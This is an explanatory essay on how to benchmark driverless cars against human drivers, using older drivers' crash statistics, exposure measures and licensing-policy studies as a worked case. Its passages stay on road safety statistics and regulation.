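# Judging AI risk against real human performance: older drivers, driverless cars and the question of how safe is safe enough

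## Judging a machine by the humans it would replace

Several companies already run driverless cars as taxis in American cities, with no human driver inside. A regulator who allows them must expect that some will kill people. Human drivers kill people too. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, which is about a hundred a day, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimated 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, a little better than the same months of 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

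So people will die whichever option the regulator chooses. Some places are making this choice now. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* reports that Boston's city council has held a tense hearing with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and that Washington state and Massachusetts have considered banning autonomous vehicles without a human driver on board.

In December 2025 the security researcher Bruce Schneier presented two opposing views in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security. A neurosurgeon likened driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers stop the trial early because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. An author of a forthcoming book on automated driving wrote that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as the testing of automated vehicles, somebody would surely have halted it, and the drug company could not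 defend itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

Researchers do not stop a drug trial merely because a patient has died. They compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, so the drug analogy supports comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Part of the objection still stands, because patients agree to join a trial, while pedestrians have not agreed to be exposed to driverless cars.

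The untreated group here is the human baseline, the rate at which people cause harm when they do the task a machine would take over. A benchmark is a specific number, computed from human data, to compare with the machine's rate. The main difficulty is choosing which people's data to use.

### Two kinds of automation

"Self-driving" covers two different arrangements. In driverless operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", the automated system does all the driving and the vehicle has no human driver. In supervised automation, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. Many privately owned cars have some form of supervised automation.

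A supervised car's crash record depends on both the system and the human supervising it. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that trained safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles of testing between September 2014 and November 2018, or about one every 23 miles. Nobody knows how many of those takeovers prevented a crash. A low crash rate in such testing is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe on its own, and not much better evidence that it is safe when supervised by an owner who is tired or looking at a phone.

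### The argument against perfection

The next summer, Slotkin (2026), the neurosurgeon in Schneier's post, argued in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people want flawless machines but accept deaths caused by human drivers as part of getting around, and that this double standard kills people by delaying a safer technology. Slotkin's example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic signals. The stalled cars made the news, although none of them crashed and nobody was hurt, while the deaths caused by human drivers that day did not. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already described waiting for perfection as a classic case of the perfect being the enemy of the good.

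The logic of this complaint comes from a 1969 argument about who should fund research. The economist Kenneth Arrow had claimed in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and had concluded that government or some other nonprofit body should finance research. In *Information and Efficiency*, Harold Demsetz (1969) objected that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal one, judged the market inadequate, and given the job to government without examining how a real government would do it. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". The securities regulator Hester Peirce applies the same point to financial regulation in *Alligators in Nirvana*, where she retells a joke by the economist George Stigler. In the joke, two singers enter an opera competition, and the judge hears the first sing with some flaws and immediately gives the prize to the second.

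Demsetz's argument is roughly that we can choose only between arrangements that could really exist. If the present arrangement falls short of the ideal, that doesn't show that another would come closer. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes him as writing that whether Arrow's market could be improved upon "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". Improvements also have costs. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls them inefficient for it. Ignoring such costs is the "free lunch" fallacy. Finally, every arrangement has to work with people as they are, including their dislike of risk and their habit of taking less care once they have insurance. The best choice is therefore the available arrangement that comes closest to the ideal. The long extract in Conversable Economist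 (2021) makes clear that Demsetz still accepted the ideal as a standard, provided that all the practical options are compared with it.

Driverless cars should be judged against the human drivers they would replace, so they should not have to be perfect to be allowed on the road. A regulator who rejects one because it will one day kill somebody has not considered how often those drivers kill people.

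But the argument also applies to machines, which enthusiasts for the technology mention less often. Demsetz was defending an existing arrangement against an untried one, and on the roads the existing arrangement is human driving. Regulators can't establish whether machines would kill fewer people just by counting how many human drivers kill; they also need evidence about the machines. The best-known example of this mistake is the statistic that human error causes 94% of crashes, which is used to suggest that a computer would prevent nearly all of them. The engineer Philip Koopman told a congressional hearing that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had refuted the claim, and that computer drivers make mistakes of their own. He said robotaxis had run over charged fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street, and one had hit a stopped bus (Koopman (2023)). Goodall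 adds that cars free of human error would still share the road with human drivers, who would go on running into them. A safety case for supervised automation can also commit a version of the "people could be different" fallacy, by relying on owners to watch attentively for hours while they have nothing to do.

### What the argument leaves open

Demsetz's rule is to take the best available option, so it does not establish that beating the average human driver is enough. The options include today's drivers, the first machine to do better than they do, and the same machine after another year of work. They also include speed governors and compulsory alcohol detection, which could curb speeding and drunk driving and which Goodall notes are not mandatory in new American cars. Street design and speed limits are options too. Slotkin reports that Helsinki, after decades of lowering its limits, went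 from July 2024 to July 2025 without a single road death.

RAND considered it sensible to allow driverless cars on the road once they are safer than the average human driver, but worried that makers would then build them only as safe as the rule required. It also raised the possibility of allowing cars slightly less safe than human drivers, to deploy them earlier and gain benefits other than safety, though this would mean more crashes at first. Average risk can fall while some people's risk rises, so Koopman and Widen want protection against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups as well as a lower total risk.

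The argument also doesn't make the existing level of harm acceptable. The human baseline describes what will happen without the machine, and one can use it for that purpose while thinking it a disgrace. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) recounts a bargain that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to offer first-year law students, in which a malevolent god would make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year, chosen at random. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how cars were different. Around 1985, when Calabresi wrote the puzzle down, some 55,000 people died on American roads each year, by Wittasek's account. The students may have been inconsistent, but it seems at least as likely that hardly anyone had ever weighed road deaths as a bargain. If so, the number of deaths people put up with is a poor guide to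 the number they would approve. American laws give mixed evidence of what people would approve, since they punish speeding but don't require speed governors.

### Four comparators

The first possible comparator is perfection, meaning no crashes. It can show how far a machine has left to improve, but it is useless as a pass mark. Even a faultless driver would be in some crashes, because other people hit stationary cars. In one of the two fatal crashes that Slotkin describes as involving driverless Waymos, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a hit-and-run driver then killed the motorcyclist.

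The average driver's crash rate is the easiest benchmark to compute, since it is all human crashes divided by all human miles. But the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or texting, so a machine that only matches it is, in Goodall's phrase, "somewhere between drunk and sober".

A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard. Lawyers and engineers have tried to define such a driver in words, but Goodall tried to estimate their crash rate. The data came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers with cameras and sensors in their own cars. Analysts reviewed 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving, and noted whether the driver was impaired, tired, distracted or making an error. "Model driving", with none of these, accounted for 12.3% of the crashes and about 18.7% of the driving. Driving as a whole therefore produced crashes at roughly 1.5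 times the rate of model driving (18.7 divided by 12.3). The overall rate was 20.2 crashes per million miles, which implies a rate of about 13.5 for the model driver, a third lower.

A gap of a third is smaller than one might expect from talk of drunk drivers. Removing drunk driving alone lowers the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1, while removing inattention accounts for almost all of the fall to 13.5. The result is approximate because Goodall inferred the 18.7% from a published estimate for distraction. The crashes also include low-speed bumps that did no damage, and the gap for deaths could be very different. The model driver is an attainable standard, since real people drive this way about a fifth of the time, but no country has a population of such drivers to put on the road instead.

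The fourth comparator is the particular person whose driving the machine replaces. Suppose a machine has 15 crashes per million miles, counted the same way on the same roads. It would prevent about five crashes per million miles if it replaced Goodall's average driver, but add one and a half if it replaced someone who drives like the model driver. This comparator is the closest to Demsetz's question, because it depends on what would really have happened on that trip. It is also the hardest to measure, because most people crash too seldom to have a meaningful rate of their own, and some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home.

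### Crashes divided by what?

All of these comparisons use a crash rate, which is simple enough:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm is counted, such as miles, trips, drivers or years. A crash count means very little without it. Slotkin complains that the federal order on reporting automated-vehicle crashes does not require operators to report their miles, and calls the result "a numerator with no denominator".

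Whether crashes are counted per year or per mile can change which driver looks more dangerous. In an invented example, Anna drives 20,000 miles a year and has two crashes in ten years, while Ben drives 3,000 miles a year and has one. Anna looks twice as dangerous per year, with 0.2 crashes to Ben's 0.1. But she has had two crashes in 200,000 miles, or 10 per million, and Ben has had one in 30,000, or about 33 per million. The yearly rate is useful for estimating how many crashes Ben will have next year if he keeps driving as little as he does now. To decide whether Ben or a machine should drive the next hundred miles, the rate per mile is more useful, provided the miles are of a similar kind, since a mile of motorway and a mile of city junctions carry different risks.

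Crash counts for humans and machines also need to be comparable. If a machine's sensors log every scrape while human drivers report only the serious ones, the machine will look much worse by comparison. The crash rate in Goodall's data, 20.2 per million miles, is about ten times the national rate from official records, mainly because the cameras and sensors picked up minor bumps that official records leave out. Drivers also fail to tell the police about 15% of injury crashes and 24% of crashes that only damage property, according to an NHTSA estimate that Goodall cites.

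Deaths are harder to hide, but they are very rare. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cover ten million miles without a death about nine times in ten, so a driverless fleet's doing the same is almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract is reproduced on Schneier on Security, estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

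### Why older drivers are a useful test

Older drivers raise all of these difficulties without the complication of new technology. Many of them drive more like Ben than like Anna, so how dangerous they appear depends heavily on the denominator. An old person is also more likely to die in a given crash, so a count of deaths partly measures the frailty of the people in the car. An average across drivers of all ages plainly does not describe an 85-year-old.

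Society has long known that driving risk changes with age, and it still has to decide who may drive. Licensing authorities hold an 85-year-old to a standard below that of the average driver, perhaps an eyesight test or a doctor's form, and accept the crashes that follow. A higher standard would also do harm, because people who lose their licences may lose their means of getting to the shops or to a doctor. Anyone who would refuse a machine at a crash rate that the law allows an old person needs to explain why. Treating them differently may be justified, because an old person has a claim to get about that a taxi company does not, and because a software fault, unlike a fault in one person's driving, could spread overnight to several thousand cars.

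## What crash records show about older drivers

In 2024, Americans aged 85 and over were slightly less likely than those in their early forties to be driving in a fatal crash. But they are about five times as likely per mile driven. Both comparisons use figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

The table below uses IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). The middle column is the number of car drivers in fatal crashes divided by the number of people that age, including those who don't drive. The right-hand column is the rate per mile for 2022.

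| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people, 2024 | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 17.0 | 7.5 |
| 20–24 | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| 40–44 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| 65–69 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| 70–74 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| 75–79 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| 80–84 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| 85 and over | 13.3 | 7.9 |

The columns differ because the oldest people drive so little. Dividing miles by population gives roughly 1,600 miles a year per person aged 85 and over, and more than 10,000 per person in their early forties.

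Rates per licensed driver leave out most people who have given up driving. The National Safety Council (NSC) found that in 2024 the fatal crash rate per licensed driver tended to fall with age through the 65 to 74 group, then rose slightly at 75 and over. Insurance claims also cover minor crashes. Cox reports in *Older drivers*, an overview for IIHS, that drivers aged 65 to 69 have the fewest claims per insured vehicle. Claims start to rise after about 70 but stay well below those of the youngest drivers. So a driver of 67 looks good on all four measures, but a driver of 87 can look better than a 42-year-old or worse than a teenager, depending on the measure.

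The mileage figures come from a household survey and are less reliable than the crash counts. The fatal crash rate per mile jumps from 1.6 in the early forties to 2.2 in the late forties, then drops to 1.4 in the early fifties, even though the number of crashes falls steadily over those ages. The jump comes from the survey's implausible estimate that people in their late forties drove 39% fewer total miles than people in their early forties. Errors of this size are too small to explain the rise after 80, but they could account for the difference between 2.1 and 2.8.

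Older drivers' crash rates have also fallen. Cox and Cicchino (2021), in *Continued trends in older driver crash involvement rates in the United States*, found that fatal crashes per licensed driver fell by 43% from the late 1990s to 2018 among drivers aged 70 and over, compared with 21% among middle-aged drivers (35 to 54). In 2017, for the first time, drivers in their seventies had fewer police-reported crashes per mile than middle-aged drivers. This was partly because middle-aged drivers' crashes per mile had risen substantially in recent years, according to IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop* (2020). A driverless car that had to match middle-aged drivers would therefore have faced an easier test in 2017 than a few years earlier.

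Drivers in their seventies still had more fatal crashes per mile than the middle-aged, even with fewer crashes overall.

### Crashing more or dying more

A driver's chance of dying per mile is the product of two things:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

The first factor partly reflects how people drive, while the second depends largely on fragility, the chance that a person in a crash dies or is badly hurt.

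Li, Braver and Chen (2003), in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates*, applied this formula to American drivers from 1993 to 1997. Men of 80 and over had 1,126 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles and 9.28 driver deaths per 1,000 crashes, which gives 10.45 deaths per 100 million miles. Men aged 30 to 59 had 374 crashes per 100 million miles and 2.16 deaths per 1,000 crashes, which gives 0.81 deaths per 100 million miles. Per mile driven, the oldest men died at 13 times the rate of the middle-aged men, because they crashed 3.0 times as often and were 4.3 times as likely to die in a crash.

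Li and colleagues divided the excess between the two causes by taking logarithms, which turn a multiplication into a sum. Fragility's share is ln 4.3 ÷ (ln 4.3 + ln 3.0), or 57%. The share is larger in younger groups. Among men of 70 to 74, who crashed only 1.1 times as often per mile as middle-aged men, fragility accounted for 87% of the excess. Across all the older groups with raised death rates, the share ran from about 60% to 95%.

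A fragility share of 57% doesn't limit what better driving could prevent to the remaining 43% of the excess. If men of 80 and over had crashed only as often as middle-aged men but stayed just as fragile, their death rate would have dropped from 10.45 to 3.47, which removes 72% of the excess. If they had been as robust as middle-aged men but crashed as often as before, it would have dropped to 2.43, which removes 83%. These two reductions add up to more than 100% because crash rate and fragility multiply each other.

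Deaths per crash is also an imperfect measure of fragility. Men died more often per crash than women at every age, though they are not more fragile. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to speeding, drinking and not wearing seat belts. Older drivers wear belts more and drive more slowly, so the measure probably understates how fragile they are. Police records add to this understatement because they include a minor crash that breaks an 80-year-old's rib, while a 40-year-old might drive away from the same crash without reporting it. This raises the number of crashes recorded for older drivers and lowers their deaths per crash.

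Those figures are thirty years old, but later research has found a similar pattern. Cicchino (2015), in *Why have fatality rates among older drivers declined?*, compared drivers aged 70 and over with drivers aged 35 to 54 in 1995–98 and again in 2005–08. Older drivers' higher death rate was due more to their higher risk of dying in a crash than to their higher risk of crashing. The share due to the risk of dying in a crash had grown by the second period because older drivers' crash rates had improved so much. Among drivers aged 75 and over, the death rate fell faster than it did among middle-aged drivers, and fewer crashes accounted for 68–74% of the difference. Cox reports similar results on fragility for 2016 to 2023.

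An 85-year-old is as easily killed in a crash in the back of a driverless taxi as at the wheel. Li and colleagues made the same point about licence restrictions, since an old person who stops driving is still fragile as a passenger. Driverless cars could reduce the number of crashes and perhaps their speed, but they wouldn't make the passengers less fragile. Comparing their passengers' deaths with those of drivers of all ages would therefore overstate the cars' danger if they carried mostly old people and understate it if they carried mostly young people.

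### Low-mileage bias

People who drive few miles tend to have more crashes per mile, whatever their age. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, describe an earlier study in which low-mileage drivers crashed at six times the rate of high-mileage drivers. Older drivers had a higher crash rate than other age groups only among the low-mileage drivers.

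One explanation is the type of road. People who drive a lot do much of it on freeways, where crashes are less common because there are no junctions or parked cars. Suppose that Anna and Ben, the invented drivers with 10 and 33 crashes per million miles, drive equally well, and that each would have 40 crashes per million miles in the city and 5 on the freeway. If Anna does a seventh of her driving in the city and Ben does four-fifths of his there, their overall rates are 10 and 33, and the difference is due entirely to where they drive.

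Another explanation is that people drive less when their sight or thinking declines, so the low-mileage group contains more people with these problems. This can't be the full explanation, because young low-mileage drivers also have high crash rates. But where it is true, the high rate reflects real danger.

Rolison and Moutari tried to correct for the roads without knowing which roads people had used. They reasoned that city drivers make short trips and take longer over each mile, and built a new measure of exposure:

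risk-exposure density = (minutes driven ÷ miles driven) × number of trips

Men aged 70 and over drove 6,258 miles a year in 14,111 minutes over 813 trips, which gives a density of about 1,830. The density for men in their sixties was about 1,560. The older men drove 26% fewer miles but had 18% more exposure by this formula. Rolison and Moutari compared driver deaths from 2002 to 2012 using several denominators. The table shows the risk at 70 and over as a multiple of the risk at 60 to 69.

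| Deaths divided by | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Risk-exposure density | 1.09 | 1.22 |

On the last line, most of the extra risk of old age has gone. Rolison and Moutari conclude that mileage alone is misleading, and they are probably right, but their own measure seems to remove real risk as well. If failing eyesight makes a man drive slowly, his minutes per mile go up. The formula treats that as extra exposure and lowers his estimated risk. It also leaves out the length of a trip, so 800 trips of five miles count the same as 800 trips of fifty miles at the same speed.

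The result is also hard to reconcile with older drivers' fragility. In Li and colleagues' figures from the 1990s, a crash was about 1.9 times as likely to kill a male driver of 70 or over as one in his sixties. Unless that gap had almost closed by the 2000s, a ratio of 1.09 for deaths would mean that men over 70 crashed far less than men in their sixties for the same exposure, which few people would believe. Rolison and Moutari acknowledge that they could not separate fragility from crash risk.

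How to handle low-mileage bias depends on whether we are judging a driver or setting a benchmark for a machine. Ben's overall crash rate doesn't show that he drives badly. But a machine that took over his trips would also have to drive in the city, so the fair benchmark for it would be the human crash rate on the same streets.

### Inferring exposure from the drivers who were hit

Some researchers use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which doesn't require mileage data. When only one driver in a collision made a mistake, the other was more or less whoever happened to be passing, so the drivers not at fault can serve as a sample of the traffic. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* gives the usual calculation, which divides a group's share of the drivers at fault by its share of the drivers not at fault. If people over 75 made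 up 6% of the drivers at fault and 2% of those not at fault, they would be causing crashes at three times the rate expected from their presence on the road.

Gomes-Franco, Rivera-Izquierdo and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Association between Driver's Age and the Risk*, used this method on 118,364 drivers in Spanish crashes from 2014 to 2017. Compared with drivers aged 35 to 44, drivers over 74 had about 3.3 times the odds of causing a crash, those aged 65 to 74 had 1.65 times the odds, and those aged 18 to 24 had about 2.2 times the odds. The researchers also tested how much of the excess they could explain by the type of road, the hour, the light, the traffic and the age of the car. For the oldest drivers, these factors explained less than a tenth of it, which suggests that city streets are not the main reason older drivers crash more.

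Still, 3.3 may be too high. The Spanish register includes only crashes in which somebody was hurt, and the researchers treated every driver in a single-car crash as responsible. An old man who hits a wall is more likely to be hurt, and so to enter the register, than a young man who hits the same wall. The estimate could also err in the other direction. If older drivers are slower to avoid other people's mistakes, they would appear too often among the drivers not at fault, which would make them seem to drive more than they do and understate their risk.

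Quasi-induced exposure can also give very different results from crash rates per kilometre. Lardelli-Claret, Luna-del-Castillo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of two methods to assess the effect of age and sex*, used both methods on Spanish drivers aged 18 to 64. Men aged 18 to 20 had 2.0 times the risk of men in their late forties by quasi-induced exposure, and 13.4 times by crashes per kilometre. Nobody has shown which estimate was more accurate.

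In 2007 David Loughran and Seth Seabury of RAND avoided both mileage and police judgements of fault. They used a method that Levitt and Porter had devised in 2001 to study drunk drivers, which needs only the number of fatal two-car crashes between drivers of various ages. Suppose the traffic consists of old drivers and other adults, who meet at random. Call an old driver's chance of causing a crash r times another adult's. Mixed crashes then become more common, relative to crashes within each group, as r moves away from 1. With some algebra the amount that each group drives cancels out:

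(mixed crashes)² ÷ (old–old crashes × adult–adult crashes) = (r + 1)² ÷ r

RAND illustrates the logic with invented counts. With 100 old–old crashes, 100 adult–adult crashes and 200 mixed crashes, the left side of the equation is 4, so r is 1 and the groups are equally risky. With counts of 75, 100 and 225, the left side is 6.75 and r is about 4.5.

Loughran and Seabury used data on crashes between 1975 and 2003 to estimate that, after correcting for fragility, drivers aged 65 and over were 16% more likely to cause a crash than drivers aged 25 to 64. Drivers aged 15 to 24 were 188% more likely. People in an older driver's car were nearly seven times as likely to die in a crash as people in a car driven by someone aged 25 to 64. The extra risk of causing a crash was 18% when older drivers were defined as those 55 and over, and 9% when they were defined as those 70 and over. RAND explains this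 drop by suggesting that the worst drivers stop driving, so those still on the road at 70 are a select group.

The 16% estimate is sensitive to small errors, because the formula gives 4 for equally risky groups and only 4.02 when one group is 16% riskier. If older drivers tended to use the same streets at the same hours, they would meet each other more often than chance predicts, which could easily hide a larger difference. Loughran and Seabury guarded against this by comparing drivers within particular places and times of day. The formula also gives the same answer for a relative risk of r as for 1 ÷ r, so they had to assume from the start that older drivers were at least as risky as other adults. They could not estimate the risk of the very oldest drivers, who are few and would make little difference to the average for everyone over 65.

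In the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, which covers 2014 and 2015, drivers in their seventies had 301 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, slightly fewer than drivers in their thirties, forties or fifties. Drivers aged 80 and over had 432, about a third more than drivers in their thirties to fifties but fewer than drivers in their twenties. In an earlier AAA Foundation report, drivers aged 80 to 84 crashed about as often per mile as drivers aged 25 to 59, and drivers aged 85 and over crashed about as often as drivers in their early twenties. These figures and the RAND estimate make it likely that most people in their seventies drive about as safely as middle-aged people, and that average safety gets clearly worse somewhere in the eighties. The Spanish study is a reason to suspect that the decline starts sooner.

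### Harm to other people

Who dies in older drivers' crashes matters for licensing decisions. Cox reports that in 2023, 57% of the people killed in crashes involving drivers aged 70 or over were the older drivers and 12% were their passengers. The 2024 figures from IIHS were 57% and 13%. The other 30% that year were people in other vehicles, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. In crashes involving drivers under 30, people outside the young driver's car made up 46% of the dead.

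But shares like these can mislead. Old drivers often die in crashes that a younger driver would survive, and each such death raises the drivers' share without reducing the number of people killed outside the car. Rates are a better guide. The AAA Foundation found that, per mile driven, drivers aged 80 and over were involved in about 22% more deaths of people outside their car than drivers aged 30 to 59, but fewer than drivers under 30. Their own death rate was more than six times that of drivers aged 30 to 49.

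More recent figures cover deaths of motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Dividing IIHS's 2024 death counts by its 2022 mileage figures gives 0.59 of these deaths per 100 million miles in crashes involving drivers aged 70 and over, 0.44 for drivers aged 30 to 69, and 1.2 for drivers under 30. The oldest group's rate is about a third higher than the middle group's and about half the youngest group's. None of these American figures shows who caused the crashes.

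Japanese police investigate collisions at the scene and record who was mainly responsible. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara (2024), in *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan*, analysed nearly 1.9 million at-fault collisions from 2016 to 2020. Per 100,000 licensed drivers, men aged 85 and over caused 661 collisions a year, compared with 501 for men in their late forties and 1,811 for men aged 18 and 19. Women aged 85 and over caused 571, nearly twice the 294 for women in their late forties.

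Drivers aged 85 and over hit pedestrians at a higher rate than drivers of the same sex in their late forties. The rate was nearly twice as high for women and about 1.25 times as high for men. Collisions with cyclists were also more common among older drivers, though the difference was small for men. Ichikawa and colleagues suggest that older drivers react too slowly when somebody steps or rides into the road, especially on narrow residential streets with no separate pavement.

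They nevertheless conclude that older drivers do not pose a high risk to others, mainly because older drivers injure no more people outside the car per crash they cause than other drivers do. That reasoning leaves out how many crashes they cause. The tables can also be used to calculate how many deaths outside the car drivers caused per 100,000 licensed drivers a year. Men of 80 and over caused about 2.4 and men in their late forties about 3.2, which supports the conclusion. Women of 80 and over also caused about 2.4, but women in their late forties caused only 0.9. The figure for older women is rough because it is based on 52 deaths in five years. Older drivers of both sexes would look worse per mile, since they drive less.

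Drivers' ages may affect whom the police blame for a crash. RAND suspects that older drivers are more willing than others to accept blame. When one driver dies, only the survivor can describe what happened, and the survivor is usually the younger driver.

### What older drivers get wrong

According to Cox, failing to give way is the most common error among older drivers who crash, and police cite them for it more often than they cite younger drivers. In a national study of serious American crashes, the most common error by drivers aged 70 and over was "inadequate surveillance", which covers failing to look and looking without seeing. They were also more likely than drivers aged 35 to 54 to misjudge a gap in traffic or another vehicle's speed.

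These errors matter most at junctions. In 2024, collisions with other vehicles at junctions made up 43% of fatal crashes among drivers aged 80 and over, compared with about 24% among drivers aged 20 to 64. Li and colleagues report that in the 1990s, drivers aged 75 or over were about five times as likely to die in a side impact as drivers aged 30 to 59, and about three times as likely to die in a frontal one. Cars often hit each other side-on at junctions, so older drivers' fragility partly explains the high share of deaths there.

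Alcohol plays a small part in older drivers' deaths. Only 10% of the drivers aged 70 and over who died in crashes in 2024 were above the usual American blood alcohol limit of 0.08%, compared with 38% of those aged 16 to 59. Because a driverless car never drinks, it has an advantage over the average driver who dies on the road, but a much smaller one over an older driver. To do better than an older driver, it would have to be good at noticing cyclists and judging gaps in traffic.

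Age is a crude way to identify the people who make these mistakes. Cox reports that many older drivers with poor sight, poor memory or illness already avoid night driving and motorways, but some don't, including some with serious cognitive impairment. To stop the dangerous drivers, an authority has to identify them among about 35 million American licence holders aged 70 and over, most of whom drive about as well as anyone else.

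## What changes in licensing rules have done

Licensing authorities have tried to pick out the dangerous minority with eye tests, road tests, memory tests and compulsory visits to a licence office. The rules differ from place to place and change over time, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments, even though the authorities didn't assign drivers to the tests at random. The better studies compare crashes before and after a change in the law, and check the result against people the law hardly affected.

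### Renewing a licence in person

Many American states now let drivers renew by post or online, though some still make older drivers come in. *Renewing licence in person cuts deaths among elderly drivers* reports that Grabowski, Campbell and Morrisey (2004) analysed all fatal crashes in the 48 contiguous states to see what happened when states changed their rules. Eye tests, road tests and more frequent renewal made no detectable difference. In-person renewal was associated with 17% fewer daytime deaths among drivers aged 85 and over, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

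*Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (Tefft, 2014) used a longer run of data, from 46 states between 1986 and 2011, with drivers aged 40 to 54 as the comparison group. With compulsory in-person renewal, the fatal crash rate was 0.72 times as high as without it among drivers aged 85 and over, and 1.05 times as high among the middle-aged drivers. Dividing 0.72 by 1.05 gives 0.69, a reduction of 31% relative to the middle-aged drivers, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 52%. A compulsory eye test had a similar effect (a 36% reduction) where drivers could renew remotely, but made no further difference where they already had to renew in person. Tefft found no clear effect of any rule on drivers under 85.

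Tefft's main table has 49 of these comparisons, covering seven rules or rule variants in seven age groups, and only the 31% and 36% results were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. But both concern the oldest drivers, among whom an effect is most likely, and Grabowski and colleagues had already found one of them, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

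A bigger difficulty is that Tefft counted crashes per head of population, so if a rule makes people stop driving, the crash rate falls whether or not those people were dangerous. In 2004 Florida began to require an eye test of drivers aged 80 and over who renewed by post or online. McGwin and colleagues, whose work Tefft describes, found that fatal crashes in this age group then fell by 17%, with no such fall in two neighbouring states. A fifth of eligible drivers never tried to renew. Of those who tried, 93% succeeded, so about 6 in every 100 eligible drivers applied and failed. Some of those who never tried would presumably have stopped driving that year anyway.

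Tefft also suggests that licence office staff may notice problems at the counter. In Missouri, they made 27% of the referrals for medical review, mostly because the driver had trouble walking or seemed confused or frail.

*Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used records of 19 million drivers involved in crashes in 13 states from 2000 to 2019. Seven of those states loosened their rules during that time, allowing longer gaps between renewals or requiring fewer visits. Across the 13 states, drivers aged 65 to 74 who seldom had to renew in person had 8% more crashes per head than those who always had to. But the same comparison gives a rough estimate of 15% more crashes among drivers aged 40 to 54, whom renewal visits should hardly affect, so the states with looser rules may have more crashes for other reasons. When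 the analysis was limited to states that had changed their rules, the 8% difference fell to 2%.

The evidence on drivers aged 75 and over is more persuasive, though imprecise. Their crash rate rose by an estimated 11% in the states that loosened licensing rules (with an interval from a 5% fall to a 30% rise), while the rate for drivers aged 40 to 54 fell by about 8%. Hamann and colleagues found 18% more injuries among the older drivers when they allowed five years for a change to take effect, with an interval that starts at zero. They had no data on miles driven, so crashes could have increased because more old people kept driving, not because older drivers had become worse at driving.

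### Road tests

Illinois long required drivers aged 75 and over to take a road test at every licence renewal. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Illinois mandatory on-road driving test for older drivers* (2016) compared insurance records in Illinois and four neighbouring states from 2011 to 2014, with drivers aged 55 to 74 as the comparison group. Insured driving by people aged 87 and over, measured in vehicle-years, was 27% lower in Illinois than expected from the neighbours' figures. The gap was 44% in urban areas, perhaps because people there can more easily manage without a car. The drivers who remained made 5% fewer collision claims.

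These figures allow a rough estimate of how dangerous the missing drivers were, meaning those who gave up or failed the test. If 100 drivers would make 100 claims without the test, the 73 who remain with it make 73 × 0.95 = 69.3 claims. The 27 missing drivers would have made the other 30.7, about 14% more per driver than average. For drivers aged 81 to 86, the same calculation using claims for injuries to other people makes the missing drivers about 55% riskier than average. So the missing drivers were worse than the rest, but most of them can't have been very dangerous.

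Even this may overstate the test's benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute had no data from before Illinois introduced the test, so any long-standing difference between the states would look like an effect of the test. Illinois also made drivers renew every year from age 87, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the test from that of the frequent renewals.

New Hampshire had a road test for drivers aged 75 and over until 2011. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Where Older Drivers Are Put to Test* reported that 15% to 18% of those tested failed each month. Yet Cox notes that insurance data showed no benefit like the one in Illinois. Tefft also found no effect of road tests on fatal crashes, but with only three states to study, he could easily have missed an effect.

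Road test results do seem to reflect crash risk. *Driving licences and medical screening in old age* (Siren and Haustein, 2015) describes a study of New Zealanders aged 80 and over who had passed a road test, some after several attempts. Each failure before the pass was associated with a 33% higher crash risk.

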